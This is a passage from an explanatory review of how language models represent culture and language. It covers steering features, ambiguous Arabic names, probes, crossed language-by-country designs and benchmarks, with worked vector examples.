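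Across the eight countries with separate scores, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.60 with neither a cultural prompt nor steering, and 0.65 with either or both. Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.53 with neither, 0.59 with the prompt, 0.62 with steering, and 0.62 with both. Zou and colleagues conclude that the prompt and the features supply largely the same information, which would make sense if the features had much the same effect as naming the country.

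Khanuja and colleagues tested statements without names, but on topics that differed between countries, whereas Zou and colleagues kept the topics the same but used different names. Both groups used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with sparse autoencoders from the same public collections. A researcher could therefore test whether the features Zou and colleagues found also respond to the name-free statements of Khanuja and colleagues. A feature that did so would be detecting more than names, although it could still represent a famous dish.

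### When an Arabic name is also an ordinary word

Names can cause a different problem when they have a second meaning in one language. *Makloube* is a rice dish from the Arab world, and its name is also the Arabic word for "flipped". A model may extract the dish's name from an English sentence but miss it in the same sentence in Arabic. This doesn't happen with lasagna, which has only one meaning in both languages.

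*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) studied this with 58,086 names of Arab and Western people, places, foods and other things, each in Arabic and English. Naous and Xu translated Arabic social media posts into English and inserted different names into the same texts. The model had to extract the name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B for five of the categories.

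| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

The English results make it less likely that the model represents Arab culture poorly, which the Arabic results for places alone might suggest. However, many of the English results are so close to 100% that a modest difference might not show. Comparisons within Arabic provide stronger evidence about the cause.

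Naous and Xu estimated how common each name is by counting it in a large collection of web text. The models generally did best on names that occur between 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did poorly on some very rare names, as expected, but also on names that occur more than a million times. A lack of training data would not explain the poor results on these common names, many of which are also ordinary Arabic words.

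The researchers then used a dictionary to sort frequent place names by whether they had other meanings. Even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on the ambiguous names, while most models were near 90% on the others. Accuracy also varied between Arab countries with the share of each country's place names that were ambiguous. It was highest for countries such as Comoros, where place names come from the Comorian language and rarely have another meaning in Arabic. Western place names seldom have a second meaning when written in Arabic, and accuracy on them was close to 90% for every country.

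An Arabic name can also have a meaning in Persian, Urdu, Pashto or Kurdish, which use the Arabic script too. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is the Persian word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and foods the more often the same string appeared in these languages. The effect was weaker for personal names, possibly because speakers of these languages use many of them too.

Tokenization makes the ambiguity worse. Models did worst on names that formed a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word. A common word often gets its own token, so the model starts from the same vector whether the text means "flipped" or the dish. Larger Arabic vocabularies contain more of these whole-word tokens, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on single-token names.

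These encoding causes do not explain every difference. In another test, the models had to fill blanks where only an Arab name would fit. They still often chose Western foods and drinks, in English as well as in Arabic. Ambiguous Arabic words cannot explain the English result, so some of the preference must have another source, such as the cultural balance of the training data.

An ambiguous name can also distort a concept direction if it appears on only one side of a pair. If *makloube* appears in the hospitable text but not in the inhospitable one, the meaning "flipped" may become part of the hospitality direction. Researchers can avoid this by using the same names on both sides and preferring names with a single meaning.

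### Myths that models recognize but cannot name

A model may also have information about a culture that it fails to use in its answers. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested this with mythology, where different cultures often have a figure for the same role. They took 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god (Zeus, Jupiter or Thor, for example), from an established index of folk-tale motifs and looked for a figure for each role in ten traditions. Using shared roles restores much of the matching across cultures that local items usually lose, but four of the 270 combinations of role and tradition had no figure, including the Finnish flood figure and the Egyptian forest spirit.

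The researchers tested 18 models in three ways. In the first test, a probe had to identify a figure's tradition from the model's activations at the figure's name, in a sentence that gave the name and role but not the tradition. In the second, a multiple-choice test, the model had to pick the right figure for a tradition from the ten figures that fill the same role. In the third, the model had to produce the name without being given options. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy in the first two tests.

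| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Mean of 18 models | 79% | 67% | 26% |

In every model, the most common outcome was a correct probe and a wrong free answer. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent the cultural distinctions but lose them when producing an answer, often by defaulting to a dominant tradition. Activation patching supports a late effect, because copying activations between prompts about different traditions changed the model's preferred name mostly when the activations came from the last quarter of the layers.

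The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the tests give the model different information. The figure's name appears in the sentence that produces the probe's activations and in the multiple-choice options, so only the free answer requires the model to recall it. People too can often recognize a name as Finnish without being able to name the Finnish sky god. A classifier given only the letters of the names identified the tradition 60% of the time, so spelling alone is a strong clue. The probe's accuracy was 19 points higher on average.

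The errors only partly support the idea that a dominant tradition replaces the right answer. When a model was wrong on all five wordings of a question, its answers agreed on their first word only 1.1% of the time. If the model were consistently substituting a figure such as Zeus, its answers should have agreed more often. The multiple-choice errors fit the idea better, at least for Rome, where 49% of the wrong choices were the Greek figure with the same role, compared with about 11% expected from random errors.

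The names a model could produce also depended on the language of the question. English questions worked better for Greek and Egyptian figures, by 24 and 18 points, while Finnish and Chinese questions worked better for figures from those traditions, by 6 to 7 points. The researchers attribute this to the languages in which people now write about each mythology. A low score on culturally grounded items is therefore weak evidence that the model has no representation of the culture, especially if it has to produce names. The probe results can instead overstate what the model represents, because recognizing that a name is Finnish does not require knowing what the figure means to Finns.

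### What remains after translating the text and masking names

*Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording and names reveal about the source of a text. Twelve models wrote stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations, in English and Chinese and, for nine of the models, in French. Other models extracted 4,562 cultural markers from these texts, such as Thanksgiving, croissants and the abacus, and rated how relevant each marker was to the context associated with each language. On a seven-point scale, markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the context of their source language than for the other two on average. By itself, this would suggest that the models adapt their content to each culture.

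The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the language from which each marker came.

| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.991 |
| Translated into English | 0.721 |
| Translated, with names masked | 0.558 |
| Guessing | 0.333 |

Translation removed about 41% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and masking the names removed another 25%. The remaining third could reflect cultural content or topics, since a dish translated as "chicken in wine" may contain no name to mask. The classifier used text representations from a separate model, so these figures apply to the texts, not to the activations of the models that wrote them. A study of concept directions could make the same comparison by extracting a direction from each of the original, translated and masked versions.

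Masking works better in some languages than in others. Feng and colleagues also trained a probe to tell whether a text's main character was female or male, then deleted names and direct gender terms. In English, the probe's score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from almost 1 to 0.63 for stories and 0.77 for news. In Chinese, it fell from about 0.99 to 0.67 for stories and 0.65 for news. In French, it stayed at 0.99 for stories and 0.96 for news, because French also marks gender in its grammar. If a researcher masked English and French texts in the same way and compared their concept directions, the grammatical cues left in the French texts could look like a cultural difference.

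### A matched example: opening a gift

If two countries disagree about whether an act is polite, a researcher can describe the act in the same words for both. The birthday scenario that Arif and colleagues used in CultureLens suits this approach. Cultural Atlas' *Indonesian Culture* lists opening gifts later as the norm in Indonesia, whereas in the United States, the etiquette consultancy Advanced Etiquette describes opening them at once as typical, and Immihelp's *An Honest Guide to Gifting in America* recommends opening them in front of the giver. These are short etiquette guides, so a study should first ask residents whether they agree.

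Each text would begin, "At a birthday party in Indonesia, a guest hands the host a wrapped present," or the same sentence with "the United States" in place of "Indonesia". The next sentence would have one of two endings.

| Country | Polite ending | Impolite ending |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | The host says thank you and sets it aside to open later. | The host says thank you and opens it right away. |
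| United States | The host says thank you and opens it right away. | The host says thank you and sets it aside to open later. |

Apart from the country's name, both countries have exactly the same texts. Only the act that counts as polite changes. Even so, the usual method of subtracting the impolite text from the polite one would give a misleading result. Suppose that the first entry of an activation represents what the host does (3 for setting the present aside, −3 for opening it) and the second represents politeness (1 for polite, −1 for impolite). The effect of the country on the average state cancels and can be left out. The two politeness directions are then:

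Indonesia: (3, 1) − (−3, −1) = (6, 2)

United States: (−3, 1) − (3, −1) = (−6, 2)

The cosine between the two directions is (−36 + 4)/40 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. The model represents politeness the same way for both countries, and the difference comes entirely from the act.

To remove the act, the researcher can subtract "opens it" from "sets it aside" in each country, which gives (6, 2) for Indonesia and (6, −2) for the United States. Subtracting the American result from the Indonesian one leaves (0, 4), which contains only politeness. With real activations, this difference would show whether the model judges the same act differently in the two countries.

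Malaysia can serve as a control for the effect of the country's name. Cultural Atlas' *Malaysian Culture* also says that people should not open gifts immediately, so the same calculation for Indonesia and Malaysia should give roughly (0, 0). A large difference would suggest that the names affect how the model represents the act, even where the custom is the same.

The vector (0, 4) might also represent what is customary rather than what is polite. To test this, the researcher could write four texts about driving on the left or right and repeat the calculation. Driving on the left is normal in Indonesia but not in the United States, and it has little to do with politeness. If the new vector pointed the same way as the one for gifts, the model would probably be representing local custom in general.

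People in two countries can share a concept of politeness and still judge gifts differently. A test of the concept therefore needs acts that people in both countries consider polite, such as thanking a guest instead of ignoring them. The act then contributes equally to both directions and cannot make them diverge. The set should include many different acts, because a large component common to all the texts would raise the cosine and could hide a difference in politeness. If the two directions agree, and each country's way of receiving a gift scores as more polite on that country's direction, the model represents one concept of politeness and two customs. If the directions differ by more than noise and a change of name can explain, the concept itself may depend on the country.

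## Crossing language with country, and testing the result by intervention

All the gift texts are in English. If they were translated into Indonesian, the difference between Indonesia and the United States might be larger, smaller or absent. A crossed design, with every pairing of language and country, would show which.

### Filling the four cells

Two more extractions complete the example of Hindi and English. Suppose they give these directions:

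| Prompt language | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| English | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 3) |
| Hindi | (10, 4, 0) | (10, 4, 3) |

Going down the first column changes only the language and adds (0, 4, 0). Going across the first row changes only the country and adds (0, 0, 3). These sum to the original divergence of (0, 4, 3), so the interaction is zero. The experiment now gives four vectors for four unknowns, and only one of the earlier interpretations still fits the data.

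Now suppose that the Hindi/India direction is (10, 4, 5) instead. The interaction is whatever remains after subtracting both single changes:

i = v(Hindi, India) − v(Hindi, US) − v(English, India) + v(English, US)

= (10, 4, 5) − (10, 4, 0) − (10, 0, 3) + (10, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 2)

Naming India now adds (0, 0, 3) in English and (0, 0, 5) in Hindi, so the country part is no longer the same in both languages. A researcher can report both vectors or their average, (0, 0, 4), as long as they state which.

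An interaction like this could come from Indian content that the model uses only in Hindi, or from a mistranslation that affects only the Hindi texts about India, because the formula shows where a difference appears but not its cause.

Noise also affects the interaction more than the other parts. If each direction has an independent error of typical length e, the difference between two directions has an error of about 1.4e, and the interaction, which combines four directions, has an error of 2e. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a difference between two directions therefore takes twice as many texts in each cell. Noise also gives the estimated interaction some length even when the true interaction is zero. To correct for this, a researcher can compute the interaction separately from two halves of the texts and take the dot product of the two results, which estimates the squared length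 of the true interaction and should be close to zero if there is none.

A large spread among the cells does not by itself show an interaction. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) scored gender bias in eight models on a scale from −2 to 2, using eight of the 20 combinations of four countries and five languages. The average scores had a standard deviation of 0.27 across countries and 0.44 across the eight combinations, and the paper calls the second figure the interaction. But that figure includes the separate effects of language and country. Suppose that, with two languages and two countries, one language adds 0.6 to the score, one country adds 0.4, and nothing else matters, so the interaction is zero. The four cells are then 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for the two country averages.

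### Subtracting vectors, not cosines

Many studies report only cosines, which can't always be divided into a language part and a country part, even when language and country don't interact. In the first table, which has no interaction, the cosine with English/US is 0.928 for Hindi/US, 0.958 for English/India and 0.894 for Hindi/India. Changing only the language lowers the cosine by 0.072 and changing only the country lowers it by 0.042, a total of 0.114, but changing both lowers it by only 0.106. The gap of 0.008 comes from the geometry of angles.

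The error grows when the two parts overlap. If Hindi adds (0, 4, 0) and India adds (0, −4, 0), each change alone lowers the cosine by 0.072. Together they cancel, and the cosine returns to 1. Someone working from the cosines would report a large interaction, although the vectors add without interacting.

Cosines can also miss a real interaction. If Hindi/India were (10, 3, 4) instead of (10, 4, 3), its cosine with English/US would still be 0.894, but the interaction would be (0, −1, 1).

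The vector formula can give a false interaction when activations are larger in one language than in another. Suppose Hindi activations are half as large as English ones, so that the Hindi directions are (5, 0, 0) for the United States and (5, 0, 1.5) for India. The formula gives an interaction of (0, 0, −1.5), even though switching the country to India changes the concept in the same proportion in both languages. Multiplying both Hindi directions by the same factor, here 2, removes the false interaction. Scaling each of the four directions to length 1 would bring back the problems of cosines. A difference in scale can't explain the interaction in the example with (10, 4, 5), because the first entry is 10 in every cell.

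### Culture that the language evokes

A crossed design separates the effect of language from that of country, but it does not break the language effect down further. Hindi can change a concept direction through the way the model encodes Hindi text. It can also cue an Indian setting, much as English may have cued a Western way of thinking in the bilingual students from mainland China. Naming the United States in a Hindi prompt removes this second effect only if the label fully overrides the cue.

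Suppose that the encoding of Hindi adds (0, 4, 0) and a fully Indian setting adds (0, 0, 3). When the named country conflicts with the language, the model moves only two-thirds of the way to the named country:

| Prompt language | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| English | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 2) |
| Hindi | (10, 4, 1) | (10, 4, 3) |

The interaction is still zero, so it doesn't reveal the error. The language part is now (0, 4, 1), and its last entry is Indian content that the Hindi text evoked. The country part is (0, 0, 2), which is too small. If the model had ignored part of the label only in Hindi, English/India would be (10, 0, 3) and the interaction would be (0, 0, −1), which would be a sign of the problem.

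A researcher can look for evoked culture by strengthening the country label, for example by naming the country several times or adding details of the setting. Any Indian content in the Hindi/US cell should then shrink, while the part that comes from encoding should stay the same. Prompts that name no country would show how much culture each language evokes when no label contradicts it.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* compares prompts in a country's own language with English prompts, both including a statement such as "I am from India", and treats the difference as the effect of language. In the example with an interaction, this comparison gives (10, 4, 5) − (10, 0, 3) = (0, 4, 2), which combines the language part with the interaction. Adding Hindi prompts from a user in the United States would separate the two parts. The paper interprets getting the same answers in both languages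 as sycophancy toward the stated identity, but a model that correctly used the user's country would also give the same answers.

### Everyday questions in seven languages

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, paired English with Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Persian and Sundanese, a language of West Java. For each pair, they asked questions in both languages about the United States and about a place where people speak the non-English language. Each of the four combinations of language and place had 500 short-answer questions from BLEnD, such as at what age children start preschool, for a total of 9,500. GPT-4o translated the questions for the combinations that BLEnD lacked.

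The eight models generally did better on questions about the United States, even when asked in languages other than English. In Spanish, Llama 3 8B scored 74.5% on questions about the United States and 58.9% on questions about Spain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was only one point. The higher scores on the United States are an effect of country, or at least of how much the models know about each country.

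The language that worked best depended on the country. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian than in English. On questions about Iran, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English, partly because models such as BLOOMZ had little or no Persian in their training data.

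Chinese might have helped with every question, so its 8.8-point advantage on questions about China does not by itself show an interaction between language and country. But Ying and colleagues also found that English tended to work better for questions about the United States. If English did better than Chinese on those questions, the interaction is larger than 8.8 points, because it equals the advantage of Chinese on questions about China plus the advantage of English on questions about the United States.

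Translation could also explain this pattern. Local people supplied the accepted answers in their own language, and these were translated for the cells where language and country did not match. A Chinese dish may have one common name in Chinese but several possible names in English, so a scorer could reject a correct English answer. Any loss from translation would affect only the two mismatched cells, which are the ones the interaction subtracts. Translating the matched questions and answers into the other language and back would make the four cells more comparable.

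### Neurons that appear in only one language

Ying and colleagues then looked inside Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each answer, they recorded the five most active neurons in each layer and called these the key neurons. They compared the same question in English and in another language by computing

p = |N(other) − N(English)| / |N(other)|

N is a set of key neurons, and the minus sign removes those that appear in both sets. If a question has 200 key neurons in Chinese and 80 of them are also key neurons in English, p is 120/200, or 0.6. They averaged p separately for questions about the United States and questions about the other language's home region.

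When a language worked better than English for its own region, p was usually higher for that region than for the United States, as with Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean in Llama. When it did not, as with Sundanese in both models and Persian in Qwen, p was lower. Spanish did not fit the pattern, which Ying and colleagues attribute to its similarity to English. They suggest that the additional neurons let the models use knowledge that they do not fully access when questioned in English.

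Different neurons may also have been active because the model gave different answers in the two languages. The researchers recorded neurons while the model was writing its answer, so if Llama names the right festival in Chinese and the wrong one in English, it is writing about two different things and different neurons should be active. This would raise p most where the two languages gave different scores. Restricting the comparison to questions that the model answers identically in both languages would test this explanation.

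Switching the neurons off would be a more direct test. Ying and colleagues switched off key neurons only to check their cutoff, and did not separately test those that appeared in just one language. If these neurons hold knowledge about China, switching them off should harm answers in Chinese about China more than answers in Chinese about the United States.

### The language of the persona and the language of the question

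A prompt can contain more than one language. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested such prompts on JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI that gives a probability for each answer option rather than writing text. They gave it the 24 questions of a survey based on Hofstede's work, along with a description of the respondent, such as "a young female from Saudi Arabia". The 12 Saudi personas each had an American counterpart of the same age group and gender.

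They computed scores on six dimensions, subtracted the American personas' scores from the Saudi ones, and compared the result with the difference between Hofstede's published scores for the two countries:

s = d · h / |h|²

Here d is the model's difference and h is Hofstede's. The measure s ignores any part of d that is perpendicular to h, so 100% means that the rest of d is as large as h and in the same direction. With the main version of the prompt, s was 87% in English and 62% in Arabic.

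To find the source of this gap, Asseri and Asseri combined instructions and a persona in one language with survey questions in the other.

| Language of the survey questions | Persona in English | Persona in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103.5% | 97.2% |
| Arabic | 71.6% | 70.2% |

On average, Arabic survey questions lowered the figure by 29.5 points. An Arabic persona description lowered it by 3.9 points (95% interval from a decrease of 8.9 to an increase of 1.5). Each figure in the table is a difference between two countries, so the 29.5-point drop is an interaction between language and country. Changing the persona from Saudi to American had less effect when the survey questions were in Arabic.

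In the main version, the gap between the countries narrowed in Arabic by about 30% on power distance (from 37 to 26 points) and individualism (from 74 to 54), but by about two-thirds on uncertainty avoidance (from 15.5 to 5.2). Because the narrowing was so uneven, it does not show that Arabic generally weakens the effect of nationality on the model's answers. The difference between Saudi and American personas almost disappeared in Arabic on two statements, one about avoiding having two bosses and one about never breaking an organization's rules, which suggests that the wording of particular statements matters. The study used a single Arabic translation, so a second one by other translators would help to separate the effects of wording from those of language.

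The study also tested whether Arabic evokes Saudi culture when the prompt describes no one. On a scale where 0 is the average American persona and 1 is the average Saudi persona, the answers scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, so Arabic did not move them toward the Saudi personas. When another version of the prompt described the respondent in the third person, the score rose from 0.13 in English to 0.53 in Arabic. How strongly a language evokes a culture may therefore depend on how the prompt is written.

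When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the language of its reasoning is another variable in the design. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) had models judge whether someone in a story had behaved badly, and varied whether the story was in Chinese or English and whether the model reasoned in Chinese or English. In both of the paper's datasets, reasoning in Chinese made the judgments more lenient. The language of the story had almost no effect on average, but only because Chinese stories made some models more lenient and others harsher, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

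### Two benchmarks with different results

The same thing seems to have happened in *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Part of this benchmark tests whether models notice a cultural problem that the user doesn't point out. In a Turkish example, the user's request includes, as a minor detail, a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. Native speakers chose 100 such scenarios for each of ten countries. Another model judged whether each response recognized the problem.

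Choi and colleagues compared prompts in the local language and in English for seven of the countries. Averaged over ten leading models, the recognition rate was 47.48% in the local languages and 47.54% in English. But it was 0.9 to 6.3 points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan.

If three signs favoring the local language and four favoring English were assigned to the countries at random, the chance of this exact division between European and non-European countries would be 1 in 35. The evidence is weaker if the researchers chose the grouping after seeing the results. The researchers suggest that much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing, is in English. If so, the pattern would come from what people write in a language, not from its grammar or its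 speakers' culture.

In *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a clear advantage for local languages. Their benchmark has 2,610 questions about practical situations in 51 countries and regions, written in 14 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search answered 44.48% correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English translation. Without web search, it scored 37.89% in the original languages, so translating the questions into English lowered accuracy more than turning off web search did.

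The results probably differ because CulturALL deliberately leaves out explicit hints about the culture, so the model has to work out the country from vocabulary, idioms and mentions of local institutions. One example asks in Chinese about flowers for a festival in late August. An English translation may no longer show that the answer should come from China. In XL-SafetyBench, place names and local products may still identify the country after translation, and the model needs to notice a problem rather than find a short factual answer.

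Web search could add to the difference, because a question in Vietnamese is more likely to lead to Vietnamese websites. The figures for CulturALL also come from one model and combine 14 languages, so English could still work better for some of them. The selection of questions probably doesn't explain the original languages' advantage. Lin and colleagues tried to make questions harder if several models could answer them in the original language, and they dropped those that every model configuration answered correctly. This should have lowered the scores in the original languages more than those in English.

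Adding the name of the country or region to both versions of each CulturALL question would test the main explanation. If the 8-point difference then disappeared, the original language had mainly served to indicate which country the question was about. If the difference remained, the model would seem to retrieve some knowledge more easily in the local language, or the translation would have lost something other than the country cue.

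Neither benchmark pairs every language with every country, so neither can separate a general effect of Korean, for example, from an effect that appears only on questions about South Korea. Korean versions of the scenarios about Germany would help.

### When language directions are separable

These benchmarks measure models' answers. Whether language and country are also separate inside a model depends partly on how one measures angles between vectors. In *When Language Representations Interact*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined this for languages alone. They extracted a direction for each of the 28 pairs among eight languages (English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

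They did not use activations to extract the directions. A model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, which it uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. The researchers averaged the differences between these vectors over translated word pairs. To compare two directions a and b, they replaced the usual dot product with

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the token vectors. It records how much the vectors vary in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which all tokens vary a lot. For example, let a = (5, 1) and b = (5, −1). Their ordinary dot product is 25 − 1 = 24, and their cosine is 24/26, or about 0.92. Now suppose that token vectors have a variance of 25 in the first entry, a variance of 1 in the second, and no correlation between the two. The adjusted product is 25/25 − 1/1 = 0. The directions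 looked alike only because both were long in an entry where most tokens vary.

With this adjustment, most pairs of language directions that had no language in common were nearly perpendicular. This alone is not strong evidence, because vectors with thousands of entries are often close to perpendicular after such an adjustment, as Marinov and colleagues acknowledge. They put more weight on the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages. Directions involving German also overlapped with one for capital letters, probably because German capitalizes all nouns. The same encoding effect could easily appear in a comparison between German and English concept directions.

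Adjusting the dot product does not change the vectors in a crossed design. The interaction is (0, 0, 2) with either product, because computing it requires only addition and subtraction. The choice of product can change how large the interaction seems and whether the language part is perpendicular to the country part, so studies should report which one they used. An adjustment for a middle layer would also need the covariance of that layer's activations, and estimating it from too few texts could exaggerate noise in directions where the activations vary little.

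The study has no country directions, and all eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. It therefore shows that languages can be largely separable from one another, but it does not show that they are separable from culture. Adding the language directions to the models' internal representations made words in the intended language more likely, but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

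### Where information is readable and where it has an effect

Directions that look separate may not have separate effects on a model's output. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, compared directions with their effects in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their questions concerned stereotypes about six characteristics, including age and gender, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. When asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, Llama correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish, but chose the grandfather in Dutch.

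The researchers first trained a probe at each layer to distinguish a question followed by the correct answer from the same question followed by the stereotyped one. They then used attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, to estimate how much each layer affects the model's choice. This method multiplies the difference in each activation between two runs by the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with that activation.

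In Llama, the probe was most accurate at layer 15, about halfway through the model, but the estimated effect on the answer was largest at the final layer. The distance between the two peaks was 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. A late peak in the effect is not surprising, since the final layer feeds directly into the output. But the layer where a probe identifies the country most accurately may be a poor place to change the answer.

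Tumurchuluun and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find features related to stereotypes. They switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in bias in English, Spanish and Dutch. To test whether a feature acted alike in all three languages, they divided the standard deviation of its effects by their average size. A low ratio meant that it did, with 0.5 as the cutoff. For example, a feature with effects of −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 would pass with a ratio of about 0.16. A feature with effects of −0.02, −0.08 and −0.20 would fail because its ratio is about 0.75, even though the average effect is the same.

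Only 6% to 18% of features passed, depending on the set of autoencoders. Noise could account for some of the failures, because a small error can push the ratio above 0.5 when a feature has little effect. The direction of the effects was also inconsistent. On average, switching off features increased bias about disability with one set of autoencoders and reduced it with another.

Stereotypes are not the same as national norms, and four European-script languages are a small sample. But if most cultural features behave this way, a researcher cannot assume that a country part extracted in English will have the same effect in Hindi.

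### Moving the country part into another language

The separation in the four-cell example can be tested directly by extracting the country part from English, (0, 0, 3), and applying it to the model while it reads Hindi text about the United States. If the model represents language and country separately, its answer should follow Indian norms and stay in Hindi.

Applying the vector takes some care. Adding the same vector to every activation would change only the average state m. To change the concept direction v, the addition must depend on how strongly a text shows the concept, which one can estimate as

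x = (h − m) · v / |v|²

The new activation is h + x·(0, 0, 3). This adds (0, 0, 3) for a fair text (x = 1) and (0, 0, −3) for an unfair text (x = −1). The average activation stays the same if the two kinds of text are balanced, but the Hindi/US direction changes from (10, 4, 0) to (10, 4, 3). In the example without an interaction, this is exactly the Hindi/India direction.

Several other vectors, applied in the same way and scaled to a similar length, would serve as comparisons:

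| Vector applied to Hindi text about the United States | Expected norms | Expected language |
|---|---|---|
| India minus the United States, from English | Indian | Hindi |
| India minus the United States, from Hindi | Indian | Hindi |
| Japan minus the United States, from English | Japanese | Hindi |
| A random vector | American | Hindi |

The vector from Hindi tests whether the method works. If it changes the answers and the vector from English does not, the model probably represents India differently in the two languages. If neither vector changes the answers, the layer or the intervention strength may be wrong. The researcher should choose the layer and strength on a separate set of questions, by their effect on answers rather than by probe accuracy.

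The vector for Japan rules out a general push away from American answers as the explanation. The random vector shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the output. This test also needs the country-name controls from the English experiments.

The test questions should cover topics not used in the extraction. If the country part came from texts about inheritance, questions about dividing work or sharing food would show whether it carries a broader idea of fairness. People from India and the United States should judge the answers without knowing which vector produced them. The researcher should also check the output's language and fluency, and the model's answers to questions unrelated to either country. Otherwise, a vector that makes the model worse at Hindi might be mistaken for one that changes its norms.

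Partial success would also be informative. In the example with an interaction, the country part is (0, 0, 3) in English but (0, 0, 5) in Hindi, so the English vector should have a weaker effect. The two vectors point the same way, so lengthening the English one to match would make them equally effective. If it remained weaker at equal length, the content itself would probably differ between the languages.

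Veselovsky and colleagues' English country vectors made answers more local in other languages, which is some evidence that the average state transfers. Transferring a concept direction is a stricter requirement, because the model's judgment of the same act has to change, not just the foods or cities in its answers.

The reverse experiment can help test whether the language part includes culture that the language evokes. The researcher would take the language part from the texts about the United States, Hindi minus English, and apply it to English text that also names the United States. If this vector contains only encoding, as (0, 4, 0) does, the answers may become less fluent or switch to Hindi, but their norms should remain American. If the norms become more Indian, the vector probably contains some Indian content, like the last entry of (0, 4, 1). The researcher could then remove the vector's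 component along the country part and apply it again. If the norms return to American while the effect on the language remains, the crossed design had counted some cultural content as language.
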